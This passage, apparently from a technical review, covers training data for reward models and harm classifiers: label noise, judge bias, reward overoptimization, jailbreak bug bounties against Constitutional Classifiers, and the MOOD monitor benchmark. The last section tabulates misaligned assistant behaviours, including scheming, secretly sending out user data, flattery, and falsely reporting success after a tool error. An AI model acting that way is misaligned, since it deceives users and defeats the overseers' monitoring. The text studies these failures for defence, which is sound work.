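*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for linear regression. Half the labels are correct, and the other half are too high or too low by a small amount δ, depending on a feature that should be irrelevant. As the data grow, the fitted rule approaches the true rule plus δ/√(2π), about 0.4δ, times the irrelevant feature. Further training on a small, fixed number of correct examples shrinks this error but doesn't remove it. It works better to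 use those examples to choose which of the original data to keep. If the developer picks the subset whose fitted model does best on them, the error goes to zero as the original dataset grows. The proof assumes a perfect search over all subsets of a given size, which is infeasible for a large dataset.

### Judges that like long or flattering replies

Real judges make both sorts of mistake. To find the systematic ones, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote each reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both replies in the final pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward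 models and three language models used as judges.

On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The language models chose the more flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models were closer to people on flattery, but disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. A strong preference isn't always a mistake, since the reward models chose the reply with a list in 89.5% of cases and people mostly agreed with them.

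Some of this may have come from the reward models' training data. When only one reply in a training pair used a list, that reply was marked the winner 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. These preferences are mild and may partly reflect real quality, but the reward models apparently learned to use such features as shortcuts. On the test pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

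Flattery may be the worst of these for safety, because a judge that favours agreement is likely to mistake warm encouragement of a user's delusion for good support, as in the earlier example.

Some harms have no single correct label. Readers differ, for example, over whether a joke or a reclaimed slur counts as hate speech. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on text that a language model had generated for ten tasks. These classifiers fell further behind classifiers trained on real text when the task was more subjective, and also on individual examples that people disagreed about. Suppose 60% of readers consider a certain sort of post hateful. A classifier trained on labels from many readers would learn to give such posts a score of about 0.6. If a single judge model labeled them all the same way, the data would not show that readers disagree, and the classifier would learn to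 give them a score near 1 or near 0.

Specialists' preferences can be just as hard to predict. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), three language-model judges predicted which of two hypotheses scientists would prefer, and sometimes did worse than chance. Training on scientists' ratings helped, but the best reward model reached only about 61% accuracy.

### From AI feedback to mixed labels

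Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI project, in which people judged helpfulness and a language model judged harmlessness, made model-written labels a standard part of training. The language model received a prompt meant to elicit harm, two possible replies and a written principle, and picked the reply that fitted the principle better. Anthropic trained a reward model on both the human and the model judgements, then used it to train the chatbot. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared this approach, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with the usual human feedback. People liked the summaries from the two methods about equally. In dialogue, raters judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained with AI feedback and 76% from the model trained with human feedback.

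Training on a model's labels can even work better than training on the human labels it learned from. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a language model with 125 million parameters to label response pairs for training a model ten times larger. On HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, the larger model scored 65.9 with these labels and 64.4 with the human ones. It scored 67.7 with only the 30% of labels in which the small model was most confident. A model fitted to noisy human labels can average out some of their random mistakes, which may explain the gain. But the score measures agreement with another reward model, so any preference that the small model shares with that reward model counts as quality.

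The largest public test of combining human and model labels is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people checked some labels under a strict protocol, and language models labelled the rest using similar human-checked pairs as examples in their prompts. After each of eight rounds, the researchers retrieved up to eight similar pairs for labelling for every pair the current reward model got wrong, and fewer when it was right, in proportion to its uncertainty. In the second stage, reward models and language models sorted tens of millions of further pairs without human help.

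The best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the curated pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. An experimental version that also used discarded pairs, with winner and loser swapped, reached 88.6. On the safety portion of one benchmark, RewardBench v2, the curated model scored 96.7, slightly below the 96.9 of an older Skywork model. The largest improvements were in other areas, such as choosing a correct but plain reply over a wrong one with attractive formatting.

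Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of the process mattered. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the starting model. In an experiment on the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, which could be chance. Filtering by people brought the score to 2.3 points above the starting model. In a separate experiment, people who saw only the conversation and the two replies added 0.4 points. With notes on what a good reply to that prompt should contain, they added 1.1 points, and with search engines, code execution and AI assistants as well, they added 3.2. A good part of the benefit of human labels therefore came from the checking people did before they decided.

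Driss and colleagues compared human, model and mixed labels in October 2026. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge 155,577 pairs already judged by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and it agreed with the users 68% of the time. They then trained small reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels, or on both, and tested them on 547 human-judged pairs with specialised prompts. The human labels alone gave the lowest loss, the Gemini labels alone did poorly, and the mixture fell in between.

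Two labellers who are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, so an agreement rate of 68% doesn't prove that Gemini was a worse judge than the users. If Gemini had been as accurate as the users, and its mistakes random, training on 110,000 of its labels should have worked better than training on 45,000 of theirs. It didn't, so Gemini's labels were probably less accurate, systematically different from people's, or both. The test labels also came from Arena users, so any bias that users share would favour the human training data.

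The order changed when the researchers gave every pair its own weight in the loss. They estimated how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on 3,000 separate human-judged pairs with specialised prompts, then adjusted the weights and trained again. With weighting, the reward model trained on Gemini labels came much closer to the one trained on human labels, and the one trained on the mixture did best. Model labels can therefore help when weighted individually, even if they do harm when weighted equally, but this method needs a few thousand trusted labels on the relevant kind of prompt. Weighting also improved the results from human labels. On questions in science, mathematics and coding, a reward model trained on all 155,577 human labels had a loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 that guessing would give. Weighting towards such questions reduced it to 0.557.

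### When a reward model learns the edit

Deliberate edits seem to avoid the labelling problem, because if a generator inserts an error into a good reply, the original should be better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this technique for replies about images, with the edited version used as the rejected reply in each pair.

But the edit can leave a trace that is easier to learn than the error. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that handles text and images, warns that reward models trained on such pairs often generalise badly because they learn the patterns that distinguish edited replies from originals. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, one of the studies it cites, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on POVID, a dataset in which a language model had inserted false details into correct answers about images. The reward model chose the right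 answer in 100.0% of test pairs from the same dataset, but in only 47.8% of pairs from a different dataset, slightly below chance.

The researchers then removed the images from both training and testing. Accuracy on POVID was still 99.5%, even though nobody can tell whether a description is false without seeing the picture. The inserted errors tended to come with detail that the question hadn't asked for, and the reward model had learned to penalise this extra detail. Length explained only part of the result, because accuracy stayed high when the researchers balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses.

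This suggests that any classifier trained on edited examples can be tested easily by withholding the information a correct judgement requires and checking whether accuracy falls. If harmful conversations are made by inserting a dangerous sentence into harmless ones, a classifier shouldn't be able to identify them from the other sentences alone. Li and colleagues also used this test to improve their reward model. They trained a second reward model without images, used it to find the pairs where the shortcut failed, and gave those pairs more weight. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

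The Seed1.5-VL team chose prompts with known answers, sampled several replies to each, and had existing models check the replies against the answer and the required format. Correct replies in the right format ranked first, then wrong replies in the right format, then wrong replies in the wrong format. All the replies came from ordinary sampling, without edits, so no traces of editing distinguished the preferred replies from the rejected ones.

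### Edits that remove a bias

Edited pairs can also weaken a shortcut if the developer designs them so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the longer, vaguer or more flattering version was labelled as the worse one. After further training on these pairs, the reward models still disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the longer, vaguer or more flattering version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change on a general benchmark. A language model had also rewritten the test pairs, so the gain on naturally written replies could be smaller.

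This method requires the developer to name each bias first. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which doesn't. A language model lists the qualities that ought to matter for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites replies to make one quality better or worse. Edited replies are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, so whether a reply was edited doesn't predict its label. This may be why Crome avoids the failure seen with POVID, although the experiments didn't isolate this factor.

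Crome's second ingredient is pairs without a winner. The researchers attach two replies to a question that neither of them answers and label the result a tie. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is lowest when Δ is zero. One reply may be longer, better formatted or more confident, but none of that should earn it a higher score when both are irrelevant.

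Crome raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 81.2% to 87.8%, and on safety questions from 77.5% to 87.1%, with a reward model that was built on Gemma-2-9B and compared two replies directly. Training on the quality edits without any ties did worse than every variant that included ties. When a weaker open model wrote the edits instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, overall accuracy was 85.2%, still well above ordinary training. But Crome depends on the language model's list of qualities. If the list omits something that makes a reply harmful, no edit will target it.

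Another option is to generate embeddings instead of text. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) converted each reply in 1,000 human-labelled pairs into an embedding. They trained a small network, a variational autoencoder, to compress the embeddings and reconstruct them. They then added a little random noise to the compressed versions and decoded them, which produced new embeddings near the originals, and kept the original labels. They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 16 replies and scoring that reply with an independent reward model. On HH-RLHF, the average score rose from 1.43 without synthetic data to 2.20 with eight times as much data. The best method that generated text reached 1.93 and took 18 times as long to produce its examples.

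A moderate amount of noise worked best in tests at four times the original amount of data, scoring 1.96, compared with 1.63 for too little noise and 1.51 for a large amount. Tao and colleagues prove that a synthetic winner keeps its lead over the synthetic loser, apart from a loss that grows with the noise and with the network's reconstruction error. The guarantee applies to pairs close to existing ones. Because the method generates new examples near known ones, it can produce more training data from a small set of labels, but it also copies any wrong label to all the new neighbours and cannot reach kinds of harm far from the originals.

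### A second model as a check

Discarding the labels that a second model disagrees with removes the first model's errors only when the second model doesn't share them. How much this helps therefore depends on how often both models mislabel the same examples.

| Share of the first model's mistakes that the second repeats | Labels kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent mistakes) | 68% | 5.9% |
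| 50% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

In this example, the worse the filter works, the more often the models agree. A developer who treats high agreement as a sign of good labels would choose the least useful checker in the table.

Language models share many mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Errors were highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are after adjusting for accuracy, and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that a strong model trained on a weaker one's labels gained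 more when the two made different mistakes.

Preference leakage, which Li and colleagues described in 2025, can add to the problem. It occurs when a judge favours models trained on data from a related generator. The judge and the generator may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to one product family. A developer who generates training replies with one model and uses a related one to rank the results can mistake a shared style for quality. Choosing a judge from another company removes the family connection, but the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that some shared mistakes would remain. The same overlap can also corrupt the labels of a test set.

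The extreme case is a model that labels its own replies. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, the score on HH-RLHF rose from 1.49 without synthetic data to 1.93 with text data labelled by a separate, well-trained reward model. The score reached only 1.77 when the model judged its own replies, and fell to 1.32 when the method simply treated replies with higher probability under the model as better. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Anyprefer*, warn that such self-labelling amplifies a model's existing biases. They instead gave the judge external tools, such as web search for text questions and object detectors for images. In their text experiments, however, GPT-4o both ranked the replies and judged whether the resulting pairs were good enough, so the same error could pass both stages.

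A checker adds information when it has evidence that the labeller lacked, or when it makes different mistakes. Running a program, comparing a reply with a known answer and looking up a fact all provide such evidence, which fits the large gains Skywork's annotators made once they had tools. A search can establish whether a reply recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, but not whether it encourages a delusion. A second language model may not help with delusions either, because it may have learned the same idea of good support as the first. A modest number of labels from clinicians would probably help more there than a third or fourth model's opinion.

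### Optimization finds the errors

Inputs fall into a reward model's blind spots more often than a harm classifier's, because developers use the reward model to select high-scoring replies, and a reply can score highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it.

The simplest form of selection is best-of-N, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose one reply in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every sound reply. The reward model could still look almost perfect on ordinary pairs of replies, but the chance that a flawed reply wins is 1.6% when N is 16 and 63% when N is 1,000.

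Reinforcement learning can increase the share of flawed replies much more. As with the preference training described earlier, the best solution under a penalty β for moving away from the original model multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If β is 0.1 and the flawed replies score one point above all the others, their odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which would take them from 0.1% of the output to 96%.

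*RRM* (2024) demonstrated the effect by adding the same opening phrase to 10% of the winning replies in a reward model's training data. The researchers then sampled new replies, added the phrase to some at random, and had the reward model choose the best of N. The ordinary reward model tended to choose replies with the phrase, whatever their quality. A version whose training also included comparisons with replies to other prompts was less affected by the phrase.

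In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimization continues. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and had it label the training data for smaller ones, so they could always check a smaller model's scores against the "true" ones. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the output has moved from the original model's, the true score under best-of-N selection followed

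true score = d · (a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Quality improves at first, peaks when d is a/(2b), and then declines, even though the smaller model's own score keeps rising.

Crome's results suggest that removing shortcuts helps more when the reward model chooses from more candidates. Srivastava and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the replies chosen by Crome with those chosen by an ordinary reward model. With 4 candidates per prompt, Crome's choice won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%, and the rest were ties. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. Selection with Crome also let through fewer harmful replies on harmful prompts from the WildGuardTest benchmark, with a similar refusal rate on harmless prompts, and this advantage grew with the number of candidates.

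Developers can also limit how hard they optimize against the reward model. Seed1.5-VL was trained with a small penalty for moving away from the original model on prompts scored by the reward model, partly to keep it from exploiting the reward model. The penalty was zero on prompts where a program could check the answer.

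## Harm classifiers that improved with generated examples

Several harm classifiers have improved with generated examples, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the generated text, because developers often introduce a new training set along with a better base model, a longer training run or a new threshold.

### From a written list to a training set

The best-documented case is Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic to stop universal jailbreaks. These are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Here, the field was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

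The work began with a constitution, which consists of written lists of forbidden and permitted content. The chemical weapons version, for example, forbids acquiring restricted chemicals and permits explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training wrote queries across the categories on both lists, then wrote harmful and harmless replies to each query. Another language model removed any refusals.

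The researchers then created variations of these examples by translating or paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions, or disguising the request in known ways, sometimes combining several changes. For their first system, they also used automated red teaming, in which a language model received descriptions of known jailbreaks and wrote new ones. They added a pool of ordinary harmless conversations from contractors rather than users.

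They trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads only the reply and produces a score after every token, so the system can cut a reply off partway. Each training reply has a single label for the whole text, and the classifier has to predict it from every partial version. The prediction at token t is

(1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s₁, …, s_t)

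where s_t is the classifier's score at that token and ω rises gradually from 0 to 1 during training. The maximum matches actual use, since one high score stops the reply for good. But training on the maximum alone is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. Each tried to find one approach that would extract detailed answers to ten dangerous questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. The researchers estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports described an approach that extracted answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's.

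This result alone is weak evidence that the training data was good, because the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a classifier that refuses that much will stop many attacks too. An improved version refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and let through even fewer of a random sample of the same attacks. That makes over-refusal a less likely explanation, although nobody had designed those attacks to get past the improved version.

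Sharma and colleagues then built a second system that covered only chemical weapons, with a much longer list of permitted content and smaller classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested it on 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts that used disguises absent from the training data. The chatbot blocked 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. On 5,000 random conversations from real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

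These attempts used new disguises, but all of them aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons, a topic that the constitution covers in detail. The 95% therefore measures transfer to unfamiliar wording rather than to unfamiliar kinds of harm. The researchers also chose thresholds that caught as many of their jailbreaks as possible within set limits on false alarms, which may have raised the figure slightly. The low refusal rate on general traffic doesn't extend to specialists. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one.

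The second system did not use automated red-teaming data because, in early experiments, some of the "benign" examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels noisier. Such data had helped the first system, so the researchers advise checking that each generated attack draws a harmful reply from an unguarded model and that each harmless example is clearly outside the forbidden categories. These checks do discard some informative borderline cases.

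### More data, more disguises and a list of permitted content

Sharma and colleagues varied one factor at a time and measured recall at a fixed false positive rate. Recall generally rose with the amount of training data and with the number of transformations used to disguise the examples. They ran the transformation experiment on only a quarter of the training data, so more varied disguises helped even when data was limited, much as extra textures helped Tobin and colleagues' object detectors.

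More data does not help every classifier. For a later system, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on about a quarter of their generated conversations and found that adding the rest did not improve it. Checkervarty's linear probes also stopped improving, often after a few dozen examples. Fine-tuning a language model can adjust far more weights than training a probe, which may be why fine-tuned models keep improving with more data.

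The permitted list mattered as much as the forbidden one. When Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without the generated examples of permitted content, but kept the fixed pool of ordinary harmless conversations, they found that the permitted examples had improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Harmless examples can help a classifier catch attacks because they allow the developer to set a lower threshold for blocking. Suppose a classifier was trained on little harmless chemistry and gives school chemistry questions a harm score of 0.7. The developer has to set the threshold above 0.7 to avoid blocking students, so a disguised attack that scores 0.6 gets through. If training on permitted chemistry brings the students' questions down to 0.2, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.4 and catch the attack.

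In a further experiment, the researchers removed one part of the permitted list at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless content on other subjects, or harmful content on other subjects, such as phishing scams, which this classifier was meant to leave alone. Leaving out any of the three made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single part mattered most for both. So a general pool of harmless conversations couldn't replace examples chosen to mark the limits of the rule. The researchers also reduced false alarms by adding what an earlier version had wrongly refused to the permitted list and retraining.

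### A gap in the design

The first design missed some cases where the harm is visible only when the prompt and the reply are read together. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the prompt. They then built versions that needed less compute, first with a two-stage cascade and then with a probe as the first stage. For each version, they paid people to look for attacks and counted the attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

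| System | Serious attacks found | Test queries | Serious attacks per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a way to make it answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. This result depends partly on who did the testing. Paid testers also found no fully detailed universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

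The counts are also small, so although the trend is encouraging, chance could explain any single step in it. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four serious attacks, and two or fewer would turn up by chance about one time in five. For the final system, the old rate would have given between three and four, and one or none would turn up by chance about one time in nine.

The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the earlier study to 0.05% with the new design, but most of that drop happened without the exchange classifier. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with a broader constitution and their own thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic.

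There is good evidence that the original weakness lay more in the design than in the data. The researchers made the exchange classifier by giving their existing input classifier the reply as well, with no special training. Its earlier training on generated examples was enough for it to recognise the harm once it had both halves of the conversation. The old output classifier was a smaller model, though, so some of the improvement may come from using a more capable model on the replies. The new arrangement cost about 50% more to run.

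The probe is further evidence that not every miss came from a gap in the examples. The researchers trained it on some of the same conversations as the separate classifiers, yet on about 7,000 recorded attacks its scores agreed less with theirs than theirs did with one another. Averaging the probe's score with that of one separate classifier worked better than using either alone. If gaps in the examples had caused every miss, both would have tended to miss the same attacks, and averaging would have helped little. Some gaps probably remain, though, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data that looks more like real traffic to improve the classifiers further.

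### Hate speech with a thousand real posts

Anthropic could spend heavily on generation and testing. Other projects tested whether generated text could supplement a small set of real examples. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) focused on groups that hate speech datasets tend to neglect, such as disabled people and religious minorities. They drew 1,000 posts at random from about 35,000, used small language models to generate 100,000 more, and kept up to 30,000 whose intended label matched the one assigned by a classifier trained on the original 1,000.

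They also tried two methods that needed much less computation. One repeated the 1,000 posts until there were 31,000. The other made 30,000 altered copies by swapping, deleting or inserting words or replacing them with synonyms. The table shows F1 for hateful posts, overall and for four of the seven target groups. The last two rows each show the best of 16 ways of generating posts.

| Training data | All | Origin | Religion | Disability | Age |
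|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real posts | 65.2% | 49.7% | 48.5% | 69.8% | 54.5% |
| The same posts, repeated | 65.3% | 56.8% | 57.1% | 73.2% | 55.5% |
| Real posts and word edits | 71.4% | 58.2% | 60.1% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| Real and generated posts | 70.0% | 55.9% | 57.3% | 77.4% | 59.6% |
| Real posts, word edits and generated posts | 72.2% | 59.6% | 62.8% | 80.8% | 58.8% |

With the best mixture, F1 rose by 14 points for religion, 11 for disability and nearly 10 for origin. But repeating the real posts, which adds no information, accounts for about 9 of the 14 points for religion and 7 of the 10 for origin, probably because the baseline had too little training. The baseline went through 1,000 posts five times, whereas the classifiers with augmented data went through as many as 31,000 examples three times, or almost 19 times as many training steps. Word edits outperformed generated posts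 on every group except age and took a small fraction of the computation.

Adding generated posts to word edits helped a little on this test. It sometimes helped more on HateCheck, a set of short test cases written by people. There, F1 for hate against immigrants was 10.9% without augmentation, 42.0% with word edits alone and 52.9% with the best mixture of the two. However, only 6 of the 16 mixtures beat word edits alone for this group, and some did considerably worse. Casula and Tonelli suggest that word edits make a classifier less sensitive to small changes, while generated text widens its vocabulary.

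Realism was a poor predictor of usefulness. Two annotators read 70 posts from each of the 16 set-ups, and they judged none of the posts realistic in the set-up that gave the best score for generated posts alone. The generators were small models that now look dated, so the exact ranking may not hold for current ones. Any study of synthetic data could still easily include the comparison with repetition and word edits as a control, though few do.

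### Near copies and checked rewrites

*GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) took 600 examples per class from each of two public datasets of harmful prompts, BeaverTails and WildGuard, and expanded them in two stages.

In the first stage, they added up the embeddings of all the tokens in a real example and gave the sum and the class name to a fine-tuned language model, which had to reconstruct the text. The sum doesn't record word order, so the model produced something close to the original rather than an exact copy. In the second stage, another language model rewrote the examples more freely. Each rewrite had to differ enough from its source, keep the same label and follow at least one of the rewriting instructions. If it failed, a checking model returned the reasons and the rewriting model generated another version. The final training sets had 600 original, 600 reconstructed and 1,200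 rewritten examples per class. The table shows the average F1 across classes for two types of classifier.

| Test set and classifier | Original examples | With reconstructions | With checked rewrites too | With unchecked rewrites instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 57% | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 63% | 70% | 73% | 70% |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 68% | 73% | 77% | 76% |
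| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 65% | 73% | 77% | 73% |

In all four cases, the near copies from the first stage provided most of the gain, which is consistent with the success of word edits in the hate speech experiments. Rad and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each training set, so too little training is a less likely explanation here. But they did not compare their method with repetition or word edits, so it is unknown how much the language models contributed.

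The last column shows that unchecked rewrites did worse than checked ones every time, and in one case adding 1,200 of them per class made the classifier worse than adding none. The gains were also uneven. For one of the WildGuard classifiers, F1 on controversial topics fell from 76% to 70% while the average rose. Rad and colleagues first tried generators with safety training, such as Llama 3, but switched to Mixtral because the others were less effective at writing malicious text.

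### A few generated prompts in the right style

A small amount of generated text can greatly improve a classifier when it supplies a kind of text that the rest of the training data lacks. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish classifier for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Most of their 26,248 training texts were posts and statements, but their main test, Gadzi Język, consisted of instructions to a language model, so they added 1,294 synthetic prompts in that style, about 5% of the total. Without these, the average F1 across the five categories fell from 63.3% to 47.2%, the largest drop in ten such experiments.

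Part of this gain is specific to the test. The researchers had looked at the test's style before writing their prompts, and 505 of its 520 prompts involve crime. A program that flagged every text as crime would score 91.0% on F1 pooled over all labels, compared with Baszta's 92.9%. The test also has almost no safe prompts, and the thresholds that worked best on it flagged every safe text as crime. With thresholds from a more balanced set, Baszta flagged 5.5% of safe texts, but its average F1 on Gadzi Język dropped to 49.6%.

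There is some evidence that the style transferred beyond this test. On a separate set of machine-translated prompts, wrapping a request in a role-play or fictional scenario lowered F1 by 1.9 points for Baszta and by 8.7 points for Sójka, an earlier Polish classifier. Górski and colleagues treat the difference as only suggestive, because it could be due to chance.

A commercial content filter also blocked all but 14 of the researchers' 200 requests to their generator for self-harm prompts. They filled the gap with a program that combined verbs, targets and contexts from fixed lists. Such templates produce prompts that are grammatical and easy to label, but the lists limit their variety.

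### Generated episodes for AI agents

Real recordings of AI agents causing harm are even scarcer. A classifier for agents needs whole trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent planned, which tools it called and what came back. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, generate them with a system called AuraGen. It writes harmless trajectories, inserts a risk from a chosen category, then uses a reward model to filter out poor results. The researchers use the data to train Safiron, a guard model that checks an agent's plan before the agent starts to carry it out. According to *DRAFT* (2026), developers can also adjust how hard the risks are to spot by changing how AuraGen inserts them and how strict the filter is.

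Inserting a risk into an example makes its label known, but it can also leave the kind of trace that misled the reward model trained on POVID. To reduce this danger, *StepGuard* (2026) generates safe and unsafe versions of an episode that are identical up to a chosen point, so the shared opening can't reveal the label. It also labels each action rather than the whole episode. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses a similar method for individual inputs and outputs. For each type of risk, 74 open models write pairs of texts, one risky and one harmless, that share surface features.

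Other papers focus on coverage. For each trajectory, *AgentDoG* (2026) samples the source of the risk, the way the agent fails and the resulting harm independently from three lists. Three lists of ten entries would give 1,000 combinations. As with attribute prompts, however, the lists limit what the generator will write about. *BARRED* similarly breaks a policy into dimensions, and has several models debate each label. Small guard models trained on the resulting data outperformed much larger proprietary models, and experiments that removed either the dimensions or the debate showed that both were necessary.

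### How much credit the generated text deserves

In all these projects, someone specified the cases to cover before generating examples, using a constitution, a list of risks, seed examples or a style to imitate. The tests drew mostly on the same specification. GRAID's seeds and test prompts came from the same datasets, and the held-out jailbreaks concerned a topic in the constitution. The results are therefore good evidence that generated examples can improve coverage of kinds of harm that a developer has already identified, as they did for high-stakes probes.

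A strong pretrained model could explain part of these successes. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones resisted jailbreaks better. Górski and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained four Polish-capable language models on an early version of their data. The best model reached an average F1 of 60.1% and the next best 28.2%. That gap was twice the loss from removing all the synthetic prompts.

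Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though. Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, and it was less robust than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on generated examples and refused more ordinary traffic. Giving Sonnet 32 of the training examples in its prompt did not close the gap. Haiku must have gained something from the generated data that Sonnet lacked, but that may have been knowledge of the rules as much as practice on examples. Sonnet's basic prompt described the forbidden content in a few sentences, whereas the training data reflected the whole constitution, including its long list of what to allow.

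## Harms of a kind absent from the training data

It is harder to test a classifier on a kind of harm that its developers never listed. Commercial guard models have already been trained on vast safety datasets, so a researcher would first have to discover a new type of failure, and developers would probably train the next version of the model on it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models on a deliberately incomplete dataset. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution, where "out of distribution" means unlike the data on which a model was trained.

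### Seven kinds left out

The training set contains 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, but a language model wrote the replies, aiming at a requested level of harm. A second model then scored how harmful each reply really was, and those scores determined the safe and unsafe labels. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned language models on this data and tested them on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of it. They set each threshold so that the guard model flagged 1% of safe conversations similar to those in training. These are the results for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters:

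| Kind | What the assistant does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | Gives harmful replies like those in training | 90.8% |
| Controlling | Nudges the user into self-damaging behaviour | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Reveals a hidden harmful plan in its written reasoning | 37.1% |
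| Hidden tool use | Secretly sends out the user's data or changes permissions | 2.8% |
| Deception about missing tools | Invents a tool, or reports success after an error | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Answers a programming question with vulnerable code | 0.0% |

The published average is 38.8%, but it includes the familiar harm. For the seven unseen kinds alone, the average is

(82.7 + 49.9 + 46.3 + 37.1 + 2.8 + 0.6 + 0.0) / 7 = 219.4 / 7 = 31.3%

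The last two rows are blind spots in the strictest sense, because the guard model flagged these failures less often than it flagged ordinary safe conversations (1%). In one test conversation, the user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Every sentence the assistant writes is friendly and harmless in itself, and the harm is visible only to a reader who compares the reply with the error message.

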